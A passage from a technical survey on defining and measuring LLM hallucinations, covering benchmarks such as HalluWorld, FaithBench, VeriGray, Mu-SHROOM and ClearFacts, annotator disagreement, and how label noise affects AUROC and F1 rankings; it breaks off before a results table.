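In one of their examples, an article reports that TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion when analysts expected $2.3 billion. A summary claiming that TechCorp beat expectations is a hallucination. The formula also works for software agents. If a payment page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, an agent that says it is clicking "Submit" has made a false claim about the page. An agent that sees both buttons correctly but picks the wrong one has made a planning error.

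This approach is useful because it forces designers to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. It also makes some answers easy to label. Most of the same researchers built *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes grid games and chess positions, where software has access to the full state of the world and can label answers without annotators.

Liu and colleagues answer the objection that different tasks need different fixes. They argue that retrieval helps with factual questions because it shows the model more of the reference world, but barely helps when that world is the state of a running program. This is a good argument for the shared vocabulary but a weaker one for a shared label, since a developer could use the same vocabulary and still name each error separately.

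Liu and colleagues also want to exclude "incentive errors", in which a model is unsure but its training rewards a confident answer. Their formula can't exclude them, because it checks only the claims in the output and labels false ones as hallucinations whatever caused them. Liu and colleagues themselves write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by being overconfident.

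### A score for a detector and a benchmark together

Belikova and Rykov don't try to settle on a definition. They write the score *S* of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B* as:

S(d; B) = 𝔼 [ μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) ], with ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E))

The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the benchmark's items. Suppose that a detector checks a news summary containing three claims, and that the article lacks the third:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
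|---|---|---|
| d(x, y, E) | The detector's raw result for input x, output y and evidence E | Support scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Π | The rule that converts this result into the benchmark's kind of label | Flag the summary if any claim scores below 0.5 |
| ℓ̂ | The resulting verdict | Hallucinated |
| ℓ | The label stored in the benchmark | Hallucinated |
| μ | The metric | 1 for a match, 0 otherwise |

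The benchmark *B* itself has six parts. One is the metric μ, and the other five are:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| D | The mix of items | News summaries |
| p | How the errors arose: naturally, by provocation or by insertion | Naturally |
| g | The unit labeled | The whole summary |
| 𝓛 | The available labels | Hallucinated or clean |
| λ | The annotation rule | Anything the article lacks counts |

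The detector scores 1 for this summary. Suppose the third claim is true and the benchmark changes λ to exempt true additions. The stored label becomes "clean", so the same verdict scores 0. The summary's average support is 0.6, so the developer can restore the score to 1 by changing Π to flag a summary only when its average support is below 0.5. This raises the score without improving how the detector reads the text. An experiment by Belikova and Rykov on marked spans shows how far scores can move when only μ changes.

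The formula as written suits accuracy, which averages per-item scores. AUROC compares pairs of items and F1 is a ratio of totals, so the formula fits them only if read more loosely.

Researchers can use the formula without giving up their own definitions, and it identifies exactly what differs between two results. But Belikova and Rykov set no threshold for how closely two benchmarks must match before their scores are comparable, so a strict reader could rule out nearly every comparison in the field. Similar category names don't make scores comparable either. Belikova and Rykov match RAGTruth's "baseless information" with the "unwanted extrinsic" category in FaithBench, another summarization dataset, but warn that such matches are inexact. RAGTruth's category includes true additions, while FaithBench's covers only additions that are both unsupported and untrue.

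### Narrow errors with names of their own

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that probes and similar detectors performed close to chance on unfamiliar data. The team doubts that a broad detector is the right goal. Other researchers have traced simpler behaviors, such as refusing a request, to a single direction in a model's activations, but "hallucination" may be too loosely defined to correspond to one.

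Dubanowska and colleagues compare the problem to defending image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool them. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini advised colleagues working on those defenses to limit a defense's scope instead of trying to cover every case. Dubanowska and colleagues suggest two narrow targets for hallucination research: whether a model has information about a given person or thing, and how it switches between the supplied text and what it learned in training.

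Both targets are much easier to test than "hallucination", and a failure would be easier to interpret. But neither is an error. A model can correctly identify Mary Shelley and still misdate *Frankenstein*, or rely on the supplied text as instructed and repeat a mistake in it. Someone still has to show how detecting either target relates to the mistakes users care about.

Kim and colleagues take a middle course, keeping the word "hallucination" for confident errors but dividing these into two types. If some rewording or change to the instructions or sampling settings produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, it is a "confabulation", unless the model expresses uncertainty in at least one attempt, which puts the error in a separate class that doesn't count as hallucination.

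The division has practical value. Seven uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Narrow labels can also be unstable. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction allowing the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of wrong answers to 4%, while expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

The new names can also clash with old ones. When a model gives a wrong answer but gets it right on another try, Farquhar and colleagues call the error a confabulation, while Kim and colleagues call it a semantic illusion. Conferences even differ on what counts as an invented citation, which is among the narrowest classes anyone has proposed.

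### Three hard cases

The proposals give these verdicts on three cases that divide existing datasets:

| | Unified definition | Score tied to a benchmark | Narrow classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True addition to a summary | Hallucinated only if the source counts as complete | Depends on the annotation rule | Its own class, apart from contradictions |
| Faithful copy of a false source | Clean if the source is the reference world, hallucinated if reality is | Depends on the evidence and the annotation rule | Its own class, apart from invention |
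| Refusal | Clean, unless it contains a false claim | Out of scope if it makes no checkable claim | Its own class, apart from errors |

Suppose the summary of the TechCorp article adds that the company lost a large contract that quarter, which is true but not in the article. The unified formula counts only false claims as hallucinations. For this article, Liu and colleagues adopt the rule that the source is a "complete and authoritative description of the events", so any event it omits is treated as not having happened, and the addition counts as false. Without that rule, the addition's status would be unknown and the formula would find no hallucination in the summary. In another example, they mark an invented population figure for a fictional country "unknown" because no document settles it. The formula therefore matches the usual faithfulness rule, under which any unsupported claim is a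 hallucination, only if the designer also declares the source complete.

When a model faithfully copies a false source, the conflict policy can decide whether the copy is a hallucination. Some signs in HalluWorld's grid games contradict what the model can see, and the policy gives priority to observation. A model that repeats such a sign is therefore hallucinating, even though the same words would be a faithful summary of the sign. In the chess test, Liu and colleagues found that adding a line of notation with two pieces swapped beside a correct board raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%. Under Belikova and Rykov's formula, whether a faithful copy counts as a hallucination depends on whether the evidence includes anything besides the source. A detector that measures only reliance on context couldn't settle the question alone either, because it would treat accurate and inaccurate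 copies alike.

A refusal such as "I can't answer that" makes no claim about the world, so it isn't a hallucination under the unified definition. How a benchmark labels refusals strongly affects the scores of uncertainty-based detectors. With the "I don't know" instruction, the seven that Kim and colleagues tested flagged about 69% of the responses in the uncertainty class, which includes hedged answers as well as refusals. Those flags count as successes if the benchmark labels the responses as errors, and as false alarms if it doesn't.

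But some refusals contain claims. For the TechCorp article, "The article gives no revenue figure" is false and should count as a hallucination. The opposite mistake is to answer when the evidence is insufficient. HalluWorld includes questions whose right answer is "cannot determine". In its tests on records of software work, GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of these questions wrong, compared with 5.9% of all questions. Even a lucky guess counts as an error on these questions, but it wouldn't under the unified formula because the claim isn't false.

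The unified definition settles the case of the plain refusal. In the other two cases, it shifts the dispute to the choice of reference world and its rules, and Liu and colleagues accept that these choices remain and can be subjective. The shift is still useful, because two teams that disagree over a true addition can discover that one treats the article as complete and the other doesn't. But both teams can follow the definition exactly and still rank an entailment checker and a fact-checker in opposite orders.

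### Averages and leaderboards

Despite their differences, all three camps want designers to state what counts as an error, and none argues that a single overall rate is enough. Even the HalluWorld team writes that an overall rate "conflates different failure modes". Dubanowska and colleagues ask for separate results for each task, partly because a rule that flagged every business description in RAGTruth and nothing else scored nearly as well as a leading detector on the pooled data.

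These researchers disagree about what can be combined. Liu and colleagues hope that a common template will make results comparable across tasks. Belikova and Rykov would compare scores only where the benchmarks match closely, and Dubanowska and colleagues would prefer separate targets to a better overall score.

An average over several kinds of error is meaningful only relative to the weights it gives them. For example, of two LLM judges from the discussion of uncheckable claims, gpt-6-sol missed fewer contradictions on FAVABench than jev but more fabrications. If we ignore false alarms, gpt-6-sol misses fewer errors overall only when contradictions make up more than about 43% of errors. Harm matters as well as frequency, as Reiter's example of the vomiting patient showed. If a missed contradiction does twice as much harm as a missed fabrication, the break-even point falls to about 28%.

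HalluWorld shows the same effect in a ranking of language models. These are error rates from its grid games, with an added column that gives its five categories of question equal weight:

| Model | Published average | Equal weights | Predicting consequences | Recognizing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | **5.0%** | **6.9%** | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 7.2% | **19.7%** | 1.1% |
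| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 13.9% | 47.4% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 13.6% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5 | 14.3% | 15.1% | 26.4% | **0.0%** |

Kimi K2.6 scores higher than GPT-4o on the published average but lower with equal weights, because it does badly on questions about what would happen next. GLM-5 ranks 11th of 15 models overall but first at recognizing uncertainty. GPT-5.5 leads under both weightings, so the choice of weighting doesn't change every rank.

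One leaderboard can therefore serve people whose errors come in roughly the same mix as the leaderboard's. If it also published miss and false-alarm rates for each class of error, a hospital and a search company could apply their own weights and might reasonably choose different detectors.

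## Where human annotators disagree

Publishing separate rates for each class of error helps only if people can agree on which class an error belongs to. Two annotators may label the same sentence differently because one made a mistake, such as missing the supporting passage, or because the sentence has two readings. They may also understand it the same way but disagree about what counts as a hallucination.

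A disagreement between annotators reflects an error only when one of them made a careless mistake, and correcting that mistake makes the dataset more accurate. Forcing a single label on an ambiguous sentence, or on a case where the labeling rule itself is disputed, only hides the disagreement.

### Telling a slip from a real disagreement

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a 2025 review of label disagreement, attributes labeling errors to carelessness, misread instructions and technical faults. These causes are hard to see in a finished dataset, so for *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues asked annotators to check their own work. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences for entailment and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being told who wrote it. A label counted as an error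 if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

For example, one text said a newspaper insert might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and annotators had to decide whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator said yes but later withdrew the answer. Two others said the text gives no maximum price, and stood by that.

After reading one another's answers, annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations. Removing the labels they withdrew raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Much of the disagreement therefore remained after people had retracted their own mistakes. The sentence pairs came from a set already known to divide annotators, so ordinary data should contain less disagreement. Self-review is also an imperfect way to find errors, because people can stand by a mistake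 or abandon a reasonable answer after reading someone else's.

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), Ding, Luo and colleagues separate ambiguous wording from disputes over outside knowledge. Their dataset, VeriGray, has 2,044 sentences from summaries written by language models. In one summary, a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports 2007 as the date of the protests but not of the move, so the label depends on which event the date refers to. Ding and colleagues call such sentences ambiguous.

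Another summary credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six Masters titles, while the article mentions only six green jackets. A golf fan knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but other readers would have to look it up. Ding and colleagues label this sentence "out-dependent". In the notation used earlier, where *C* is the source, and with *K* for outside knowledge, a sentence *s* is out-dependent if

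C ⊭ s, but C ∪ K ⊨ s

About 9% of the sentences are out-dependent and fewer than 1% are ambiguous, so the rule on outside knowledge matters far more in these summaries than unclear wording. The rule matters most for the stronger models. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were plainly unfaithful and 16% fell into one of the two gray classes, so its error rate is 6% or 22% depending on whether a dataset counts the gray classes as errors.

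### FaithBench: summaries that split the detectors

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset built entirely from difficult cases. The researchers ran five popular detectors on the summaries from Vectara's leaderboard: two entailment-style models from Google, Vectara's own HHEM, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They then kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of ten models' summaries. They reasoned that software already catches obvious hallucinations, so people's time is better spent on contested ones.

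Selecting summaries on which detectors disagree lowers their scores by design. When five detectors split over a summary, at least one must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries can't exceed 80%. Bao and colleagues warn that their detector rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries.

Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, marked suspect spans in the summaries. After a pilot, the team removed passages that contradicted themselves or required knowledge of European sports, which probably also removed some disagreement. The final set has 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 passages. The annotators used these labels:

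| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | People may differ on whether it is a hallucination | A delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours" |
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but supported by knowledge, common sense or logic, and acceptable to a reader | "President Biden" becomes "Joe Biden" |
| Unwanted, intrinsic | Contradicts the passage | Someone ate a pizza, and the summary has them throwing it away |
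| Unwanted, extrinsic | Neither supported, inferable nor factual | Someone ordered a pizza, and the summary calls it yummy |

Each summary gets the worst label given to any span in it. From best to worst, the labels are consistent (no hallucination), benign, questionable and unwanted. "Benign" is hard to apply because it requires both checking facts and judging what readers would welcome.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.749 when Bao and colleagues included only consistent and unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.679 when they added benign as a third class, and to 0.582 when they instead merged benign with consistent and made questionable the third class. Annotators first worked alone, then discussed their differences, but did not have to change their labels. Agreement before the discussion was sometimes as low as 0, even among experts.

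Some of the gray labels are also annotator mistakes. One article describes a day of golf with five holes-in-one, which equaled a record. A summary of it says that Camilo Villegas tied the record by scoring two. Ding and colleagues point out that this claim is false, but three of the four annotators had labeled it benign or questionable.

#### Counting benign summaries both ways

The published rates for the ten models make it possible to count how many summaries are hallucinated under each rule:

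| What counts as hallucinated | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted only | 424 of 750 | 57% |
| Unwanted and questionable | 501 of 750 | 67% |
| Unwanted, questionable and benign | 575 of 750 | 77% |

Counting benign cases as hallucinated instead of clean changes the label of 74 summaries, about one in ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often adds acceptable background, wrote a disproportionate 16 of them. Its hallucination rate rises from 61% to 83%, and it drops from fourth place to seventh. The other nine models keep their order, except that GPT-3.5-Turbo moves ahead of GPT-4o after being tied with it.

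Bao and colleagues report detector scores only with benign summaries counted as clean, so we can't tell from their results whether counting them as hallucinated would change the ranking. With 74 benign summaries out of 750, it could. Suppose two detectors give the same verdicts on the other 676 summaries, but one passes every benign summary and the other flags them all. The detector that passes them leads by 14.9 points of balanced accuracy when benign summaries count as clean, and trails by 6.4 points when they count as hallucinated. Real detectors would differ much less, but even a small difference could reorder the top three, which are within 1.2 points of each other.

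VeriGray offers some evidence that detector rankings can stay the same when gray cases are included. Ding and colleagues scored 15 detectors twice, first without the gray sentences and then with those sentences treated as a middle level between faithful and unfaithful. The top eight detectors stayed in the same order, even though the measure also changed.

#### Detector scores

The best detector in FaithBench reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where guessing would score 50%. Gray cases explain little of this poor performance, because for nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the wrong verdicts were unwanted hallucinations that the detector judged consistent.

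Bao and colleagues also scored detectors on single sentences, using the same annotations. These are six of the 16 detectors tested both ways, with their ranks:

| Detector | Whole summaries | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS, using GPT-4o | **62.31** (1st) | 49.96 (tied last) |
| o1-mini as a judge | 61.17 (2nd) | 53.54 (8th) |
| TruLens, using GPT-4o | 61.14 (3rd) | 50.08 (14th) |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.27 (7th) | 54.15 (7th) |
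| MiniCheck-DeBERTa | 55.21 (8th) | **58.39** (1st) |
| AlignScore-large | 51.96 (12th) | 55.96 (3rd) |

Across all 16 detectors, Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings is about −0.16, so a detector's rank on whole summaries barely predicts its rank on sentences. The change from labeling summaries to labeling sentences explains only part of this. In the second test, most detectors received one sentence at a time, but RAGAS and TruLens still split whole summaries into claims, and any sentence they didn't check counted as consistent. Many of the scores are also so close to chance that small differences in rank mean little.

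### When language models label first

If people miss hallucinations, a model might help them by pointing out suspect passages. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues tested this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), using two older sets of news summaries that people had already labeled, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600).

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash first checked every summary against its article, each giving a reason for its verdict and quoting the first hallucinated span it found. Two of the study's authors then adjudicated cases where either model disagreed with the dataset's label. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C but only the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

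The adjudicators worked separately at first. They could see the original label and both models' reasons, and each applied their own definition of hallucination. They agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, and then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, the final label was decided by a majority of five votes, counting one for each adjudicator, one for each model and one for the original label.

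The revised labels contain more hallucinations and agree better with both models:

| | QAGS-C, before | QAGS-C, after | SummEval, before | SummEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated summaries | 51.9% | 56.2% | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, accuracy | 86.0% | 90.2% | **88.7%** | **91.0%** (estimate) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy | **87.7%** | **96.2%** | 86.9% | 90.7% (estimate) |

The design guarantees part of this improvement. The adjudicators reviewed only cases where at least one model disagreed with the label. If both models disagreed with it, changing the label raises both scores. If only one did, the change raises that model's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. So the models' average score can't fall, whether or not the new labels are better. The review would also miss any error that both models shared with the original annotators.

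The published leader on each dataset is the same before and after the review, but the SummEval result is doubtful. By the study's counts, the 100 reviewed cases alone should have raised Gemini's accuracy by 4.5 points, more than the 3.8 points reported for the whole dataset. The same counts give GPT-5 Mini a gain of 2.4 points. With these gains, Gemini would lead by 91.4% to 91.0%.

The more serious concern is that the models' explanations may have swayed the adjudicators. On QAGS-C, the adjudicators changed 22 of the 41 contested labels, 16 of them from clean to hallucinated. A precise quotation and a plausible reason can help a reader spot a real error, but they can also make a harmless paraphrase look suspicious. Atasoy and colleagues accept that the explanations may have influenced decisions, but they had no comparison group that judged the same cases without seeing the explanations.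 Because the adjudicators used their own definitions of hallucination, some of the 22 changes may also reflect a different definition rather than a corrected mistake.

An experiment on another task suggests that labels suggested by a language model can strongly influence annotators. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people tag themes in conversations about subjects such as health and vaccines, some with suggested labels and others without. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. The models also appeared more accurate when scored against these labels. Tagging themes is more subjective than checking a summary, so the effect on hallucination labels could be smaller.

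A simple precaution is to have people label before they see the model's verdict, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) does in a study of speaker attributes. Ding and colleagues also had people label first, then used five models to find suspect labels, with a method adapted from the work on ClearFacts, a cleaned fact-checking benchmark. But one of the five models was GPT-5, which the two highest-scoring detectors on VeriGray both use, so its part in the review may have raised their scores.

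### Where an error starts and ends

Annotators can agree that a sentence contains an error and still mark different words. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) presents Mu-SHROOM, a competition to detect hallucinated spans in 14 languages. Annotators compared answers with Wikipedia and marked the fewest characters they would have to change or delete to make each answer correct.

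Even with this rule, annotators marked different spans. Vázquez and colleagues took every character that at least one annotator had marked and calculated the average share of annotators who marked it. In the test data, this average was 0.873 for Italian but only 0.485 for English. English had more annotators, which lowers the figure because a character marked by one person counts as a third with three annotators and a tenth with ten. Vázquez and colleagues found that this explains only part of the gap.

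The rule for combining annotators' marks can determine most of a dataset's hallucination labels. A 2026 competition on image descriptions counts a character of text as hallucinated if any of its three annotators marked it. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, a system paper by Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, reports that 80% to 86% of the hallucinated characters were marked by only one annotator. A majority rule would label those characters clean.

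Belikova and Rykov studied how different measures treat such variation, using the English part of Mu-SHROOM, which has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, about 11 per answer. Of 6,280 pairs of annotations that differed, 1,403 (22.3%) were nested, meaning that one annotator's marks lay inside the other's and had the same number of separate pieces. These annotators apparently found the same errors but drew the boundaries differently.

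Belikova and Rykov then treated each annotator as a detector and scored that person's marks against the other annotators' marks, combined in two ways. The majority reference contains only characters that more than half of the others marked, and the union contains every character that any of them marked.

| Measure | Majority | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 (boundaries must match) | 0.288 | 0.071 |
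| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Character overlap (shared characters divided by all characters in either) | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Span Coverage F1 is their own measure. It accepts a predicted span if the span lies entirely inside a reference span. With *P* for the set of predicted spans and *G* for the set of reference spans:

P_cov = share of spans in P that lie inside some span in G

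R_cov = share of spans in G that contain some span in P

Span Coverage F1 combines these two shares in the same way that ordinary F1 combines precision and recall.

An example shows why this score rises while the others fall. Suppose an answer claims that *Frankenstein* "appeared in 1820". The majority reference marks only "1820", while the union marks "appeared in 1820". One annotator has marked "1820" and another "in 1820":

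| Marked text | Reference | Exact match | Character overlap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1820" | "1820" | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| "1820" | "appeared in 1820" | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "in 1820" | "1820" | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| "in 1820" | "appeared in 1820" | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |

Any span that fits inside the narrow reference also fits inside the wide one, so "1820" keeps its coverage score, and "in 1820" now fits too. Exact-match scores fall because the union of many people's marks rarely has the same boundaries as any one person's. Coverage can also fall if the union adds separate spans that the annotator never marked, but in the real data the gains were larger than these losses.

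A detector can get a perfect coverage score while marking very little of each error. In a stress test, Belikova and Rykov marked a single character inside each reference span. These marks contained 3.1% of the reference characters on average, and they scored 1.000 on coverage but 0.031 on character overlap. Because such a detector could lead a coverage ranking, Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting an overlap measure as well.

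These results give a useful standard for judging detectors. A detector with an exact-span F1 of 0.29 on the majority reference would match the average human annotator, even though that score may sound poor. The results compare people rather than detectors, so they don't show how often the choice of measure changes a ranking.

One of Vázquez and colleagues' two measures avoids choosing a single boundary by checking whether a detector gives higher scores to characters that more annotators marked. Detectors made of several models can do this because the models tend to disagree where people do. In the image competition, Ehsan and colleagues found that, on average, 0.11 of the three annotators marked a character that none of their five models flagged, while 2.07 marked a character that all five flagged.

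### High agreement shows a shared rule

A dataset's builders can raise agreement by writing a stricter rule, even if the rule doesn't capture what users care about. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which describes the data behind the image competition, settles disputes over outside knowledge by counting any factual claim that annotators can't verify from the image as a hallucination. Ehsan and colleagues found that this rule led annotators to mark some correct guesses about a photograph's location as hallucinations.

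In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators reached a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 on the answers of each of 17 models. They followed the rule that a wrong answer counts as an error rather than a hallucination if the model expresses uncertainty. Another team could just as consistently count those answers as hallucinations.

Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are wrong and 15 of those express uncertainty. One team labels all 40 as hallucinated, and another labels only the 25 that don't express uncertainty. Annotators within each team could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but the kappa between the two teams' labels would be 0.67. A detector that flags every wrong answer and nothing else would have an F1 of 1.00 on the first team's labels and 0.77 on the second's.

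Annotators can also agree on a label that breaks their own rule. One FaithBench passage mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the annotators marked the summary as consistent, although the passage never gives the year, so a reader would have to look it up. Valjakka and colleagues therefore present the agreement between their annotators as a test of how stable the procedure is, and don't claim the labels are free of errors.

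## When wrong labels change a ranking and when they do not

Some wrong labels are simple mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives an example from a fact-checking dataset. The source reports that the British Government and the NHS set up a coronavirus isolation facility at Arrowe Park Hospital. The sentence being checked repeats this in slightly different words, but the dataset labels it as inconsistent with the source.

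When a correct sentence is wrongly labeled a hallucination, any detector that passes it loses a point it should have earned. If all the detectors pass it, their order stays the same. Wrong labels change a ranking when they fall mainly on items that some detectors flag and others pass.

### Random flips and AUROC

Suppose the wrong labels are random, meaning that within the truly hallucinated answers, and within the truly clean ones, a detector's scores are independent of which labels are wrong. Let *a* be the share of wrong labels among answers labeled hallucinated, and *b* the share among answers labeled clean. Each labeled group is then a mixture of the two true groups, as in the setup of *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019).

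AUROC compares a random answer labeled hallucinated with a random answer labeled clean. With wrong labels, such a pair can be any of four kinds. *A* is the AUROC the detector would have with correct labels:

| Answer labeled hallucinated is really | Answer labeled clean is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | Clean | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
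| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Clean | Clean | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| Clean | Hallucinated | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the observed AUROC:

A_obs = (1 − a − b) × A + (a + b)/2

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

A_obs − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (A − 0.5)

When labels flip at random, the gap between each detector's AUROC and chance (0.5) shrinks by the same factor. If the classes are balanced and 15% of the labels in each class flip, that gap is multiplied by 0.7. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then scores 0.71 and one with 0.75 scores 0.675, so both scores fall but their order stays the same.

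It holds as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, every detector scores 0.5, and if they add up to more than 1, the ranking reverses. The same mathematics appears in work on training classifiers. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with first showing, in 2015, that the scorer with the best AUROC on corrupted labels also has the best AUROC on correct labels. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) applies the result to cases where positive and negative labels (here, hallucinated and clean) flip at different rates.

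Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula, in which *p* is the chance that any one label flips:

A_obs = A × (1 − 2p) + p

This is the formula above with *a* and *b* both equal to *p*, which is right when the classes are balanced, as the paper's appendix assumes. In unbalanced data, the same flip rate lowers the factor more. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and 15% of the labels in each class are flipped. Thirty hallucinated answers are then labeled clean, and 120 clean ones are labeled hallucinated. Of the 290 answers now labeled hallucinated, 120 are wrong, so *a* is 0.41, while *b* is only 0.04. The factor is 0.54 instead of 0.7, and the two detectors score 0.66 and 0.64. They keep their order, but the gap has shrunk from 0.05 to less than 0.03.

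Chance can reverse a smaller gap more easily. The formula describes the average over many possible sets of flips, but a real dataset contains only one. With 200 answers, balanced classes and correct labels, the standard formula for sampling error gives each AUROC an uncertainty of about 0.03, and the gap between the detectors is 0.05. After 15% of the labels flip, the uncertainty rises to nearly 0.04 and the gap shrinks to 0.035. Separating the two detectors as reliably as before would take more than twice as many answers. Random noise favors neither detector, but in a small dataset it can still rank the worse one first.

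### F1 lacks the same protection

With F1, random flips can change the order even in an unlimited amount of data. Suppose a cautious detector and an eager one judge the same 1,000 answers, 200 of them hallucinated:

| | Cautious detector | Eager detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged (of 200) | 130 | 180 |
| Clean answers flagged (of 800) | 40 | 160 |
| F1 with correct labels | **0.70** | 0.67 |
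| F1 after 15% of labels flip | 0.51 | **0.56** |

The flips raise the share of answers labeled hallucinated from 20% to 29%, and eager flagging lowers F1 less when that share is higher. Some of the eager detector's false alarms also count as correct after the flips, because the clean answers it flagged are now labeled hallucinated. If we calculate AUROC from the same flags, the eager detector leads both before the flips (0.85 versus 0.80) and after (0.69 versus 0.66).

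Random label noise doesn't change detector rankings by AUROC, nor does it change rankings by accuracy when every label has the same chance of flipping. It can change rankings by F1, which many detector papers report.

### Changing the definition is different

When a dataset switches from one definition of hallucination to another, the labels that change are anything but a random sample. Take 100 answers of three kinds and two detectors that give each answer either a high or a low score:

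| Answers | Detector A | Detector B | Faithfulness label | Factual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 false and unsupported | High | High | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| 20 true, with unsupported additions | High | Low | Hallucinated | Clean |
| 40 plain and true | Low | Low | Clean | Clean |

Under faithfulness, A separates the two classes perfectly, so its AUROC is 1.00. B gives the 20 answers with additions the same low score as the 40 clean ones. It therefore scores the hallucinated answer higher in two thirds of the pairs of hallucinated and clean answers and ties in the rest, for an AUROC of 0.83. Under factual correctness, B has an AUROC of 1.00 and A has 0.83, because A gives false answers the same score as true ones with additions.

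Someone who regards the factual labels as correct could describe the faithfulness labels as containing 20 mistakes among 60 clean answers. If those 20 mistakes were scattered at random over the 60 answers, the noise formula, with *a* equal to one third and *b* to 0, predicts that B's AUROC would fall from 1.00 to 0.83 and A's from 0.83 to 0.72, so B would still lead. The change of definition instead puts all 20 on answers where A and B disagree.

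Even if the annotators are inconsistent and count only some of the 20 additions as hallucinations, A overtakes B once they count more than ten.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for biased labels, which are systematically wrong for particular answers. When the errors are unrelated to the scores, it reduces to the (1 − a − b) formula and handles unbalanced classes correctly. But it assumes that either of two answers from the same true class is equally likely to score higher, even if only one of them has a wrong label. In the example, A always scores the 20 true answers with additions above the 40 plain ones, so the formula would give A an AUROC of 0.83 under faithfulness instead of the actual 1.00 and would not show the reversal. Ielanskyi and colleagues are still right about the main point, that only random errors affect all methods alike.

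Human mistakes usually fall between the two cases. People make more mistakes on long documents and subtle claims, which are also hard for detectors. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the best scorer on labels with such errors can still be the best on clean ones, but only if the chance of an error depends in a particular way on how likely the item is to be positive. Researchers can't assume this condition holds for a real dataset without checking, so the practical question is how correcting the labels affects rankings.

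### ClearFacts: one verifier falls three places

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how much bad labels distort comparisons of fact verifiers, which this report calls faithfulness detectors. It uses 1,749 statements from 14 datasets, including RAGTruth and the rest of LLM-AggreFact. Each statement comes with a document and a label, supported or unsupported.

Checking an item took about four minutes, so they let language models choose which ones people would see:

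1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every statement and gave reasons. On 40% of the statements, at least one model contradicted the label.
2. GPT-4o mini, with three different prompts, checked whether the dissenting model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. Only items that passed all three checks went forward, which left 344.
3. Two of the researchers reviewed each of the 344. They judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable.

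They found 117 mislabeled items, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 where the model was wrong. ClearFacts is the collection with the 117 labels corrected and the 159 ambiguous items removed. Those 159 items, with their original labels, form a second set, GrayFacts. In one GrayFacts item, the verdict depends on whether the reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for supported statements and the F1 for unsupported ones. Ranks are in brackets:

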